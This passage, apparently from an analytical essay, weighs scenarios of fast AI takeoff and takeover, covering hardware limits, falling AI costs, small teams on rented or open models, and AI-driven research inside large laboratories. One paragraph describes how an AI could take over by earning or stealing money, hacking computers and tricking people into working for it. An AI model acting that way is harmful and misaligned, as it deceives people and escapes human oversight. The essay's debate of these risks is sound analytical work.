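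Jacob Cannell's *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* disputes the scenario on hardware grounds, arguing that the brain already computes about as efficiently as physics allows, which leaves an AI little room to improve itself. This counts against Yudkowsky's view that evolution designed the brain badly. It matters less to Byrnes's argument in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, which requires an AI only to match the brain and treats the brain's own computation as a good upper limit on the computation needed.

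The AI would then have to take over. One commenter made much the same argument as Hanson had in 2008, that the AI would depend for a long time on the industries that supply its electricity and chips. Byrnes replied that it could earn or steal money, break into computers, and hire or trick people into working for it. It probably could, but every extra person involved and every extra delivery would give somebody a chance to notice.

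Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) that needing a new method does not put AGI far in the future. He asks how large the next step has to be, and his list of landmarks includes the network design behind language models (2017), training from human feedback (2022), and models that reason before they answer (2024). If the missing idea is about as big as one of these, it could arrive soon. But a large laboratory could then add it to an existing model within months and run it on far more hardware than its inventors had. Byrnes's scenario requires an idea so different that the laboratories' models, data and clusters give them almost no advantage.

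### Small teams that build on other people's models

A small team no longer has to invent everything itself. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026), an Epoch AI report, found that the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 million today would cost $77,000 next year and $5,900 the year after. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's o3, which scored 75% on a test of PhD-level science in January 2025 for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

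The rate at which the cost of using a finished AI model falls depends heavily on the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) collected earlier estimates ranging from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year. These estimates leave out the cost of training the model, so they are not evidence that a small team could make a frontier model of its own.

Recent projects show how much a few people can now get done. In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 copies of Claude write a compiler. It was about 100,000 lines long, could compile the core of the Linux operating system, and cost roughly $20,000 at the prices Anthropic charges its customers. Peter Steinberger wrote most of OpenClaw, the program that SingularityNET imitated, by himself. Anthropic thinks companies with 100 people will probably come to do the work of 10,000 or more.

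Small teams of this kind depend on someone else's laboratory, which can watch how they use its model, raise the price or cut them off. Laboratories can also hire successful developers, as OpenAI did with Steinberger within months of his success. A team can avoid depending on a laboratory's service by downloading an open model. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the best models overall, so one person can run them at home.

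Everybody else can rent or download the same models, and the laboratories have better ones. In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, Tabarrok (2026) thinks open models threaten the leading companies less than people assume, because the companies' own models are getting smarter and cheaper. To start a takeoff, a small team would have to find an improvement that makes up for a year's delay and then keep it secret from rivals with thousands of times as much hardware. This is Hanson's UberTool scenario, except that the company rents or downloads its most important tool from its competitors.

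### A fast takeoff inside a large laboratory

AI already does part of the research at the leading companies. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment in which Claude had to choose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. It matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The article also reports that, according to METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI can do, the length of the tasks AI can reliably complete alone has been doubling about every four months. It used to double every seven months. The growth rate has therefore risen from a little over threefold a year to eightfold.

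Research as a whole has sped up much less. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median estimate was that the company's newest model let them produce about four times as much. But Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August the company did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. Both could be right, because experiments still need time on the company's processors and people still have to decide what to try. If programming takes half of a project's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the project takes 55% as long, so it goes only about 1.8 times as fast.

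Yudkowsky thought an AI that helped to improve itself would either stall or accelerate out of control. So far AI has done neither. He could reply that people still choose the direction of research, so AI does not yet improve itself on its own. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes what Anthropic thinks might happen if it did. In the most extreme of the company's three scenarios, AI improves itself and only computing power limits the pace.

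Such a limit would favour the largest companies. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At the 2026 rate, it spends as much in three days as Vicarious raised in twelve years.

A takeoff in one of these companies could still be local. The leading laboratories' public models are similarly capable, but outsiders can't easily tell how far ahead a company's unreleased models are. OpenAI's proposed Navier–Stokes proof, for example, came from an internal model stronger than Astra. If AI did most of the research, a lead of a few months might become much harder to close. But unlike the AI in Byrnes's scenario, which runs on gaming cards, such an AI would work alongside thousands of employees and run in data centres that a government can find and shut down.
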